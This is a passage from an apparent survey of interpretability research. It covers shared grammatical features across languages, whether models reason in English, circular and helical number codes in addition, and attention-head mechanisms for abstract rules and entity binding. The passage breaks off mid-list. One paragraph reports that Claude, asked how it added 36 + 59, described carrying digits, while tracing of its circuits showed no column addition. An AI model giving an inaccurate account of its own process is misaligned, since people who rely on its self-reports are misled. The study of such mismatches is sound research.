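Grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense are more abstract than objects such as books and lemons. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for such concepts in 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For the same concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. For gender, one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark it. Languages shared features about as often in Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English text, as in Aya, which was designed for many languages.

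Removing all features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61 per cent, and removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent. These figures measure the probes' accuracy, not the model's use of grammar. In a separate test on translation, changing one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the output, but some concepts needed more than one feature. Features often had to be set to unnaturally high values, which sometimes produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

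Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied an operation, verb agreement, in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They gave models a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense form. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with a different pronoun, and measured how far this moved the prediction towards the form that matches that pronoun. This showed which heads were important for agreement in each of 29 languages, in models from five families.

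The maps were similar among the 24 languages that conjugate verbs in these contexts, and less similar between those languages and the four that don't, such as Chinese. English marks agreement only in the third person singular, as in "she speaks", and its maps became more similar to those of the conjugating languages in exactly those cases. Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages also divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in similar ways.

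Fetching the subject's person and number is closer to a shared rule than a feature for "plural" is, because it is useful for any verb. But Gidi and colleagues studied only attention heads, and the feed-forward networks may select the verb endings, which differ by language. They also used only real verbs that the models conjugated correctly, so they didn't test whether the same heads would handle an invented verb.

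Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, studied translation as an operation. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that most help a model perform a task. They computed one from English words paired with French translations, for example, and added it while the model processed other English words. This raised the ranking of correct translations in French and in other languages, including Russian, Arabic and Hindi. Vectors computed from French, German and Spanish examples all shared eight of their ten highest-ranked heads in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya.

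The vector acts as a general instruction to translate, but the rest of the model still has to supply the word. A better ranking doesn't mean a correct answer, because, as Laiyk and colleagues point out, moving from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement.

### Do models work in English?

An early explanation for sharing was that models translate everything into English internally. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) examined Llama 2 with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to words at an earlier layer. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, "flower" became the likely word in the later middle layers, before the Chinese word did. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the model's concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that it literally translates into English first. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think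 In English?* (2025) found the same tendency in other models, weakest in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual, and strongest in Gemma-2-27b, the least.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) later showed, in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, that the result depends partly on the probe. They applied several probes to the same activations. The plain logit lens gave English much more weight than a version with a learned correction for each layer did. A probe that compared activations with clusters for each language also gave English less weight and favoured the languages of the task. Nobody can observe an internal language directly, so they could not determine which probe was right.

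Language models can develop features shared across languages without training on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They scored each feature from 0, for activity in one language only, to 1, for equal activity in all five. In 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese showed the same pattern. Four-layer models did not, so this kind of sharing may require deeper models.

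English still has a causal advantage in producing output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied activations from successful translations into unsuccessful ones in Gemma-3-4b. When the successful translation was into English, the output switched to English at layers 15 and 16. An activation from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. Switches to most other languages came at layers 22 to 24 and succeeded less often. Two other models showed the same order at different depths. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for largeness in Claude had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. English therefore seems to be the default output language of a system that languages partly share.

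### Different answers in different languages

If models reasoned entirely with concepts and rules shared across languages, the language of a question would matter only for reading it and writing the answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can correctly answer a question in English that requires several facts, but fail the same question in another language. The model might, for example, fail to retrieve one of the facts in the second language, or retrieve them all but not combine them. Asking for each fact separately would help distinguish these cases.

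Some failures occur before any inference begins. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, Arabic words were often split into small fragments, which the layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble. Output features were also weaker for languages other than English. Someone who believes that the model contains a symbol system could attribute these failures to that system's input and output.

Qian and Scherrer also selected reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They copied the activation at the last position from the correct run into the incorrect one. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they copied it at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, while activations from unrelated questions gave accuracy near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The later layers could therefore use a result computed in another language. But at layer 17, the model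 gave the same answer as in the run that supplied the activation in 80 per cent of cases. The activation probably carried the finished answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have reasoned correctly in the weaker language.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that agents that use tools often translate a task into English, write out a plan in English and then answer. When told to reason in the task's language, the models complied less than 1 per cent of the time. Removing the translation tool reduced agreement between languages in the three of four models that relied on English most. This effect appeared only when runs of similar length were compared; otherwise, removing the tool seemed to help. Some of the agreement between languages therefore came from written English, not from shared features alone.

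Training on a second language can change how a model represents concepts in the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 40 closely matched models with 310 million parameters each. Bilingual models represented English concepts differently from English-only models, by more than the English-only models differed from each other. The same concept could shift towards either end of a contrast in meaning, depending on the second language. Adding French words to a symbolic program's dictionary would not change its English symbols in this way.

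### How to test for a shared rule

A model could use the same concepts across languages without sharing the rules for reasoning with them. For example, it could have cross-lingual features for "parent" and "grandparent" but learn the inference from one to the other separately in each language, or only in English.

An interchange intervention with invented names could test this. A French prompt would state that Dax is a parent of Tob and Tob is a parent of Kip. A Chinese prompt would state that Dax is a parent of Wug, Wug is a parent of Fep, and Tob is a parent of Lun. Both would ask for Dax's grandchild, so the normal answer to the Chinese prompt is Fep. The researcher would then copy the part of the activation that holds the intermediate person, Tob, from the French run into the Chinese run. There are three informative outcomes:

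- Lun would mean that the Chinese run had taken Tob from the French run and applied the second step of the rule to its own facts.
- Kip would mean that the copied activation contained the finished French answer.
- Fep would mean that the copied activation had no effect on the inference.

The researcher should fit the alignment map on English prompts only, so that the map can't learn the French or Chinese answers. The model might have learned the grandparent rule separately in each language. To rule this out, the experiment could use an invented relation whose rule the model learned only in English. Disabling the components that apply the rule should then stop the inference in all three languages but leave the model able to repeat each individual fact.

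## Arithmetic circuits and the geometry of numbers

Addition allows a closer comparison than antonyms or translation do, because its symbolic procedure can be written out in full. Column addition, the method taught in schools, starts from the right. In each column it adds the two digits, a and b, and the carry from the previous column:

digit written = (a + b + carry) mod 10

new carry = 1 if a + b + carry is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

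Here "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. To add 36 + 59, we start with the units column, where 6 + 9 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. The same two rules work in every column, so they can add numbers of any length. The carry is a variable computed in one column and used in the next.

Language models write the answer from left to right, which makes addition harder because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. Exact addition in a single pass is still possible in principle despite the limits on fixed-depth transformers, because a network can check all columns for carries at once. A column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right add up to at least 10 and the digits in every column in between add up to at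 least 9.

### How a circle can add

If the digits 0 to 9 are placed around a circle at multiples of 36 degrees, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The circle gives the last digit of 15 and loses the full turn, which is the 10 that column addition would carry.

A network can store an angle θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Adding the vectors for 7 and 8 doesn't add their angles. It gives a vector at 270 degrees, halfway between them. Adding the angles x and y takes multiplication:

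cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

A linear step cannot multiply one input by another, but the non-linear step in a feed-forward network can help. For example, squaring p + q gives p² + 2pq + q², which contains the product pq.

A circle with ten positions identifies only the last digit, but several circles with different periods can identify a larger number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* compares this to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after several divisions. For 36 + 59, four circles give:

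| Period | Angle between neighbours | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 36° | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 36 | 59 | 95 |

In principle the period-100 circle is enough for any answer below 100, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of more than 1.8 degrees gives the wrong number. With a period of 1,000, the limit would be 0.18 degrees. Circles with shorter periods make such errors less harmful. If the period-100 circle only places the answer between 92 and 98, a 5 on the period-10 circle determines that it is 95. The period-100 circle then has to be right only to within 5, or 18 degrees. However, each further digit needs another circle, while column addition reuses the same rules.

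### Circles for days, months and numbers

Researchers first found circular codes in small networks trained only on modular addition, which means finding the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) summarises this history. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the networks that generalised well had arranged the numbers in circles. Later studies identified two algorithms that use these circles, called "clock" and "pizza". The clock algorithm adds angles, while the pizza algorithm starts from half the total angle and doubles it. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a similar mechanism in another small transformer, where the inputs to the neurons closely matched the sum of two cosine waves, one for each number. A circular code is enough to solve modular addition because the task needs no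 carry.

Engels and colleagues searched language models trained on ordinary text for features that need more than one dimension. Such features cannot be split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and examined the space each group covered. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in the right order.

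These circles are exceptions to the idea that each feature is one direction. On a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, but on the circle they are neighbours. The exception is limited, though, because each circle lies in a plane within the activation space, so a linear probe with two outputs can read it.

The models also answered questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B was right on 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral 7B was right on 31 and 125. To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. A circular representation is not enough for circular arithmetic, however, since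 GPT-2 also has these circles but answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly.

Language models' representations of ordinary numbers have a linear component as well as a circular one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled these representations as a generalised helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

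One test of the helix ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the point on the fitted helix for the right number. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the complete activation and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of it with the same number of dimensions as the helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

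Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect against imprecision. A straight line fitted the representations of the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Yet when they added numbers by their positions on it, they got fewer than 20 per cent of answers below 100 right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J.

They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other models. For some other tasks, such as integer division, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers does not extend directly to longer ones.

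### Rough size and last digit

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) instead describes this kind of computation as a collection of rules of thumb. The study covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, scores highest because many neurons raise its score at once.

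Disabling the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other problems. Problems that the model got wrong still had matching neurons, but these gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorisation.

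The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds to even answers can be described as reading a circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers uses the number's rough size. In both accounts, the model combines weak evidence from many sources to produce one answer.

Anthropic found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same method that traced how the model produces antonyms. For 36 + 59, one path computes the rough size. Its features respond first to additions of a number near 36 and a number near 60, then to sums near 92. A parallel path computes the last digit. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

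The model needs a step between the operands and the sum because a simple neuron can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. Such a neuron adds up a contribution from each operand and is active if the total is high enough. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these use the same four contributions, even though neither equals 5.

Interventions largely confirmed the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, which fits the pattern less well because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

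The last-digit feature also works outside explicit sums. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year before the journal's founding was 1959. The publication year is the sum of these two numbers, so it had to end in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 contribute to the answer 27.

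When asked how it had got 95, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic's analysis of that prompt found the same parallel paths and no column addition. The model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, which can happen separately from learning to add. A model's description of a rule is therefore not evidence that it used the rule.

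The rough sum already includes the carried ten, and neither path stores the carry as a separate variable. If the estimate is wrong by more than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is 10 too high or too low. GPT-J, a different model, makes this kind of mistake. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry also makes an answer 10 too low, but only when the units add up to at least 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for GPT-J's errors to follow this pattern and concluded that missed carries weren't the cause.

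### One mechanism for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers. If models represent months on a circle, they might be expected to move around it instead. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in a single pass.

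Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the parts of the activation that hold the starting month and the number of months to add. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, they could swap either value between prompts with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked much less often, and the activation also held the result. Yet they could not reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

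They then copied results between tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their copied results produced different numbers. When the model gave the wrong month, the copied activation still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so many errors arise when the model converts the sum back into a month.

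Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, account for most of this layer's contribution to addition. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and mostly the same ones are important for numbers, months, days and hours.

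About 17 of these neurons may also show how the model combines its two inputs. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the activation. On questions about months, days and hours, these roughly 17 neurons take one reading from each input, which gives the kind of product needed to add angles. Two other neurons respond to odd and even sums, and disabling them shifts probability towards neighbouring numbers, as expected if small circles help to correct the large ones.

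This is some of the better evidence for a variable that can take values from different domains. Feucht and colleagues found directions for the circles using only ordinary sums, then used those directions to change the model's answers about months, days and hours. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual size, which made the activations unnatural. The study covers one model and does not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

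The mechanism's number code alone cannot distinguish 14 from 114. All six periods divide 100, so the two numbers have the same position on every circle. When the researchers copied a result of 14 into an ordinary sum, the probability of 114 rose as well, and 114 sometimes became the answer.

A periodic pattern alone does not show that a model can use numbers in this way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. A linear probe trained to read a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors scored 85, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's vectors had a stronger period-10 pattern, but a probe on them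 did no better than guessing because other variation among numbers with the same last digit hid the pattern.

The training task can make a model more likely to develop usable circular codes for numbers. Fu and colleagues found that models developed these codes when trained on sums whose answers spanned several tokens, where each token required a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer fit into one token, whether the codes developed depended on the training method.

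### Carrying in longer sums

Most of these experiments use numbers that fit into a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading each digit as a separate token might work differently. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found distinct circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a model that reads single digits, Qwen3-4B, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. This is the closest comparison with column addition, because the model writes one digit at a time and each digit depends on a carry. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14. The carry potential for the hundreds is

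14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

This rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the model should write 6, and the full answer is 651.

In this account, errors occur when noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. Wen and colleagues estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With this noise, their formula gives an error rate of about 34 per cent for a carry potential of 1.02, about 2 per cent for 1.10 and almost zero for 1.50. The actual errors followed this pattern fairly closely, with an R² of 0.80. They were concentrated where the carry potential was near a whole number, and most were off by one.

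The researchers could also change the digit the model wrote by moving its activation along the direction that separates one carry from the next. Cases close to a threshold needed a smaller shift. Probes recovered the sum of a column's digits, ignoring tens, with 98.6 per cent accuracy and the carry with 96.8 per cent. Recomputing doubtful digits from the probes' readings raised digit accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. In a separate comparison, recomputing with both probes gave 86.7 per cent. Replacing the probe's column sum with the true one raised this to 90.5 per cent, and replacing the carry instead raised it to 96.0 per cent, so the carry was the main source of error. The evidence comes mostly from the last layer, and Wen and colleagues have not traced the circuit that computes the carry potential.

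This mechanism becomes less reliable when the carry depends on distant columns. If the three columns to the right add up to 999, the carry potential is 0.999 and nothing is carried. If they add up to 1,000, it is 1.000 and the carry is 1. The difference of 0.001 is one fiftieth of the estimated noise, and each further column makes the smallest difference ten times smaller. Column addition avoids this by rounding in every column, so it only has to distinguish a total of 9 from a total of 10, however long the numbers are.

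Small transformers trained specifically on arithmetic can come closer to the school method. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer model trained on addition handled the digits in parallel streams but did badly on one rare kind of problem. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication with a suitable text format represented the carry explicitly, with its values arranged on a ring. The paper notes that the training data of large language models never forced them to learn systematic carrying, so their use of heuristics doesn't show that transformers cannot learn it.

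### Whether exactness on a finite range is enough

A circular mechanism that added every pair of numbers below 100 correctly could arguably count as symbolic, despite its limited range. A computer's basic addition circuit also handles only numbers of a fixed size, and it runs on continuous voltages that the hardware treats as 0 or 1. Engineers can also build exact arithmetic from remainders. The mechanism in Llama accepts different values in each position and works whether they come from numerals or months. Within its range, it could therefore perform an operation over variables in Marcus's sense.

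The argument against this is that a program can add numbers too long for a computer's addition circuit by using the circuit repeatedly and passing the carry from one block of digits to the next. Only memory and time limit the length. The circles in Llama have no comparable way to extend their range. Qwen3-4B does produce long answers digit by digit, but if Wen and colleagues are right, it estimates each carry from the columns to the right instead of using an exact carry from the previous column.

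Their account also gives limitivism a definite limit, zero noise, at which rounding the carry potential down would always produce the same carry as column addition. With any fixed amount of noise, the two carries can differ, and each additional column that could affect the carry requires about ten times more precision. A model that writes out column addition in its chain of thought does not need this increasing precision, because each carry becomes a discrete token.

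## Intervention experiments on variables, rules and inference steps

Lines and circles can represent numbers because numbers have an order, but the grandparent rule has to work for any names, which aren't ordered. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism that general. Their task required a model to apply a rule to arbitrary tokens.

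### A rule over arbitrary tokens

The task has two rules for sequences of three tokens. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first. Under ABB, it repeats the second. The model sees two complete examples and has to finish a third:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

These examples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". The researchers chose tokens at random and used different ones in each example of a problem, so associations between particular tokens don't help. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules. Llama-3.1 70B got 95 per cent of the problems right after two examples.

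Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the third token of each complete example. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the two match. It copies the matching token's place in the example, not its identity, and this marks "iac" as an instance of A. The second "ptest" gets the same mark.
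2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete example, where the mark is A both times, and so predict that the missing token is also an A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use the prediction A to attend to "ks", the A of the unfinished example, and copy it to the output.

The predicted variable is a pointer. It specifies where the value is but doesn't contain it, which computer scientists call indirection.

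### Separating the variable from the token

An activation that represents "this is an A" is hard to distinguish from one that represents "this is *iac*", because the same token carries both kinds of information. Yang and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts in which the same token fills different variables:

| Rule | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
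| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The complete examples end in the same tokens under both rules, and both prompts have the answer "ks". But the final "iac" is an A in the ABA prompt and a B in the ABB prompt. The researchers copied a head's output at these final tokens from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. The model should still answer "ks" if the output holds only the token, but should predict a B and answer "ixe" if it holds the variable. Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, copying over a finished answer couldn't produce it.

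For retrieval heads, the researchers instead kept the missing variable the same and changed only its value. Both prompts followed the same rule, but one ended in "ks ixe" and the other in "ixe ks", so the missing variable was A in both.

They measured each effect using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

effect = (ixe − ks after patching) − (ixe − ks before patching)

If patching raises the logit of "ixe" from 8 to 11 and lowers that of "ks" from 12 to 10, the effect is the change in their difference, 1 − (−4) = 5.

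In Llama-3.1 70B, the variable had an effect at the third tokens in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. The token had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. The three-stage account predicts this order, and a fairly small selection of the model's 5,120 heads produced it. Disabling the heads of any one group, starting with the strongest, soon brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. The researchers had to disable almost all the control heads to do the same damage. They copied whole head outputs instead of fitting an alignment map, so the objection that an unrestricted map can find any algorithm doesn't apply here.

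### How abstract the variables are

The heads' outputs reflect the variable more than the specific token, but they are not purely abstract. Yang and colleagues tested whether outputs from different prompts were more alike when the variable was the same or when the token was the same. For symbol abstraction heads, the similarities correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected for variables and 0.24 with the pattern expected for tokens. For symbolic induction heads, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.03. A linear probe trained to tell variable A from variable B on one set of tokens was more than 98 per cent accurate on entirely different tokens, so part of the output represents the variable in the same way whatever its value.

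The variable pattern was somewhat weaker when the model answered wrongly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation fell from 0.63 on correct trials to 0.49 on errors. A limitivist would expect the symbolic description to fit less well where the behaviour departs from the rule. Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them.

It is also debatable whether A is a variable or just a position. In this task, A always comes first and B second, so "repeat the A" and "repeat the first token" are the same instruction. In tests with four-token rules such as AABA and ABCB, position within the example explained the symbolic induction heads' keys and queries, which determine where the heads attend, better than the identity of the preceding variable did.

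This doesn't necessarily count against the symbolic interpretation, because a variable in a computer program is also an address in memory. But a program can assign an address to any item, while the model may depend on the fixed layout of the examples. In ordinary text, the facts needed for the grandparent rule can come in any order, with other sentences between them. Adding irrelevant tokens at different places in each example would test how much the mechanism depends on the layout.

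Within this task, the model meets two of the four requirements for symbolic reasoning: it binds a variable to a new value in every problem, and it applies the rule regardless of which tokens appear. However, all the tokens come from the model's vocabulary, so each already has a trained vector. The task also requires no derivation and little structure beyond three positions.

### Other models and tasks

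Yang and colleagues ran the same analysis on 13 models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was almost perfect and had all three types of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, but they had heads of the other two types.

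This suggests that symbol abstraction is the stage that older models lack. The researchers think it may appear only with enough parameters or training data. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 model about 2 billion, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) later found similar heads in a small model.

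Two further tasks involved relations other than "same". In letter-string analogies, Llama-3.1 70B had to change [w x y] to [w x z], given that [i j k] becomes [i j l]. It solved 99.2 per cent of these problems, and 82.0 per cent of a version in which the first letter moves back one place in the alphabet. In verbal analogies, it had to complete word pairs with a synonym, as in "lazy : idle", or an antonym, as in "energetic : idle". It preferred the right word to a word with the opposite relation in 77.0 per cent of synonym problems and 88.4 per cent of antonym problems, where chance is 50 per cent.

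The three stages appeared in both tasks, but often in different heads. Symbolic induction heads with a strong effect on antonyms tended to have a weak effect on synonyms (correlation −0.63). Even ABA and ABB only partly shared their symbol abstraction heads (correlation 0.49). Llama appears to have several mechanisms with the same organisation, whereas a symbolic interpreter uses one mechanism for binding and matching under every rule.

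In the letter task, the feed-forward networks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The model seems to retrieve "y" and then convert it to "z". The symbolic stages therefore select the input, and a separate component that encodes the alphabet converts it.

### How examples strengthen the circuit

A single example, such as "iac ilege iac", is logically enough to distinguish the pattern ABA from ABB. But Gemma 2 2B followed ABA only 17 per cent of the time after one example, 93 per cent after four and 99 per cent after ten. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines what the additional examples change inside the model.

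Wessel found that additional examples mostly strengthened heads that already took part, rather than bringing in new ones. The same leading heads were active from one example to ten, with some changes in their ranking, while their effects grew as much as eightfold. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B showed a similar pattern, with more reordering in Qwen.

Wessel then copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. A prompt with no examples, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", has no right answer, so "accuracy" means how often the model predicts the token that the rule requires. The table gives the percentages for Gemma 2 2B on the ABA rule.

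| Heads copied from the ten-example prompt | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 31 | 71 |
| Symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with different tokens | 23 | 54 |
| Retrieval heads | 18 | 67 |
| All available stages | 56 | 88 |

Without examples, the symbol abstraction heads have no third tokens to mark, so "all available stages" means the other two. Wessel raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent by replacing the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads. Copying the outputs of 16 heads outside the circuit had no such effect. Given the same unfinished example, the model produced the example's first token after patching from an ABA prompt and its second after patching from an ABB prompt.

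The 56 and 88 per cent figures overstate how much of the rule transfers on its own. The ten-example prompt ended with the same unfinished example as the prompt that received its activations, so the retrieval heads could carry over part of the answer. A better test copies only the symbolic induction heads' activations, from a prompt whose tokens are different and so can't supply the answer. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 1 to 23 per cent with no examples and from 17 to 54 per cent with one. Different tokens worked as well as matching ones in Llama but had about half the effect in Qwen. By this measure, the rule is abstract in Llama's symbolic induction heads but partly tied to particular tokens in the two smaller models.

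Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from the average outputs of the heads in the circuit. Adding the ABA vector, multiplied by 25, to Gemma's activations raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. Without scaling, accuracy reached only 2 per cent. Disabling the retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 86 to 13 per cent, so the vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs those heads to find the token.

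In Gemma the rule has a strength, and when that strength is low, other influences determine the output, whereas a symbolic program fully applies any rule it has identified. Wessel describes the task as essentially a three-column table plus a copying operation, and leaves open whether richer reasoning works the same way.

### How models link entities to attributes

A retrieval head can find the A of the unfinished example only if the model has linked A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that models do this with binding identifiers, which Feng and Steinhardt described in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024). Given "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome", a model adds one tag, b₁, to the activations for Ann and Paris, and another, b₂, to those for Bob and Rome:

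Ann + b₁, Paris + b₁, Bob + b₂, Rome + b₂

When a prompt pairs people with cities, a model can give each person and their city matching tags. If a later question mentions Ann, attention can then select the city whose tag matches hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags, which led models to assign the cities to the wrong people. They found the mechanism in all sufficiently large models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The tags don't depend on who or what they link, so they meet part of the requirement for variable binding.

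Unlike tensor products, binding identifiers bind by addition. Adding all four vectors together would lose the pairing, so the mechanism depends on separate slots for the items, as Yang and colleagues point out. A transformer provides these slots at its token positions.

Later studies examined how models use such tags. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), gave models short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object. They found that the model assigns each character, object and state an identifier based on its order in the story. It stores one copy of this information with the item to be recalled, as an address, and another at a later token, as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the item to the later token. This is also indirection, but the task has more structure than ABA because the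 model must track which character did what to which object.

Identifiers based on order become less reliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), studied nine models on ten binding tasks. If a text contains "Ann loves pie" among many similar statements and then asks who loves pie, a model can find Ann in three ways:

- by position, as the person in, say, the fourth statement
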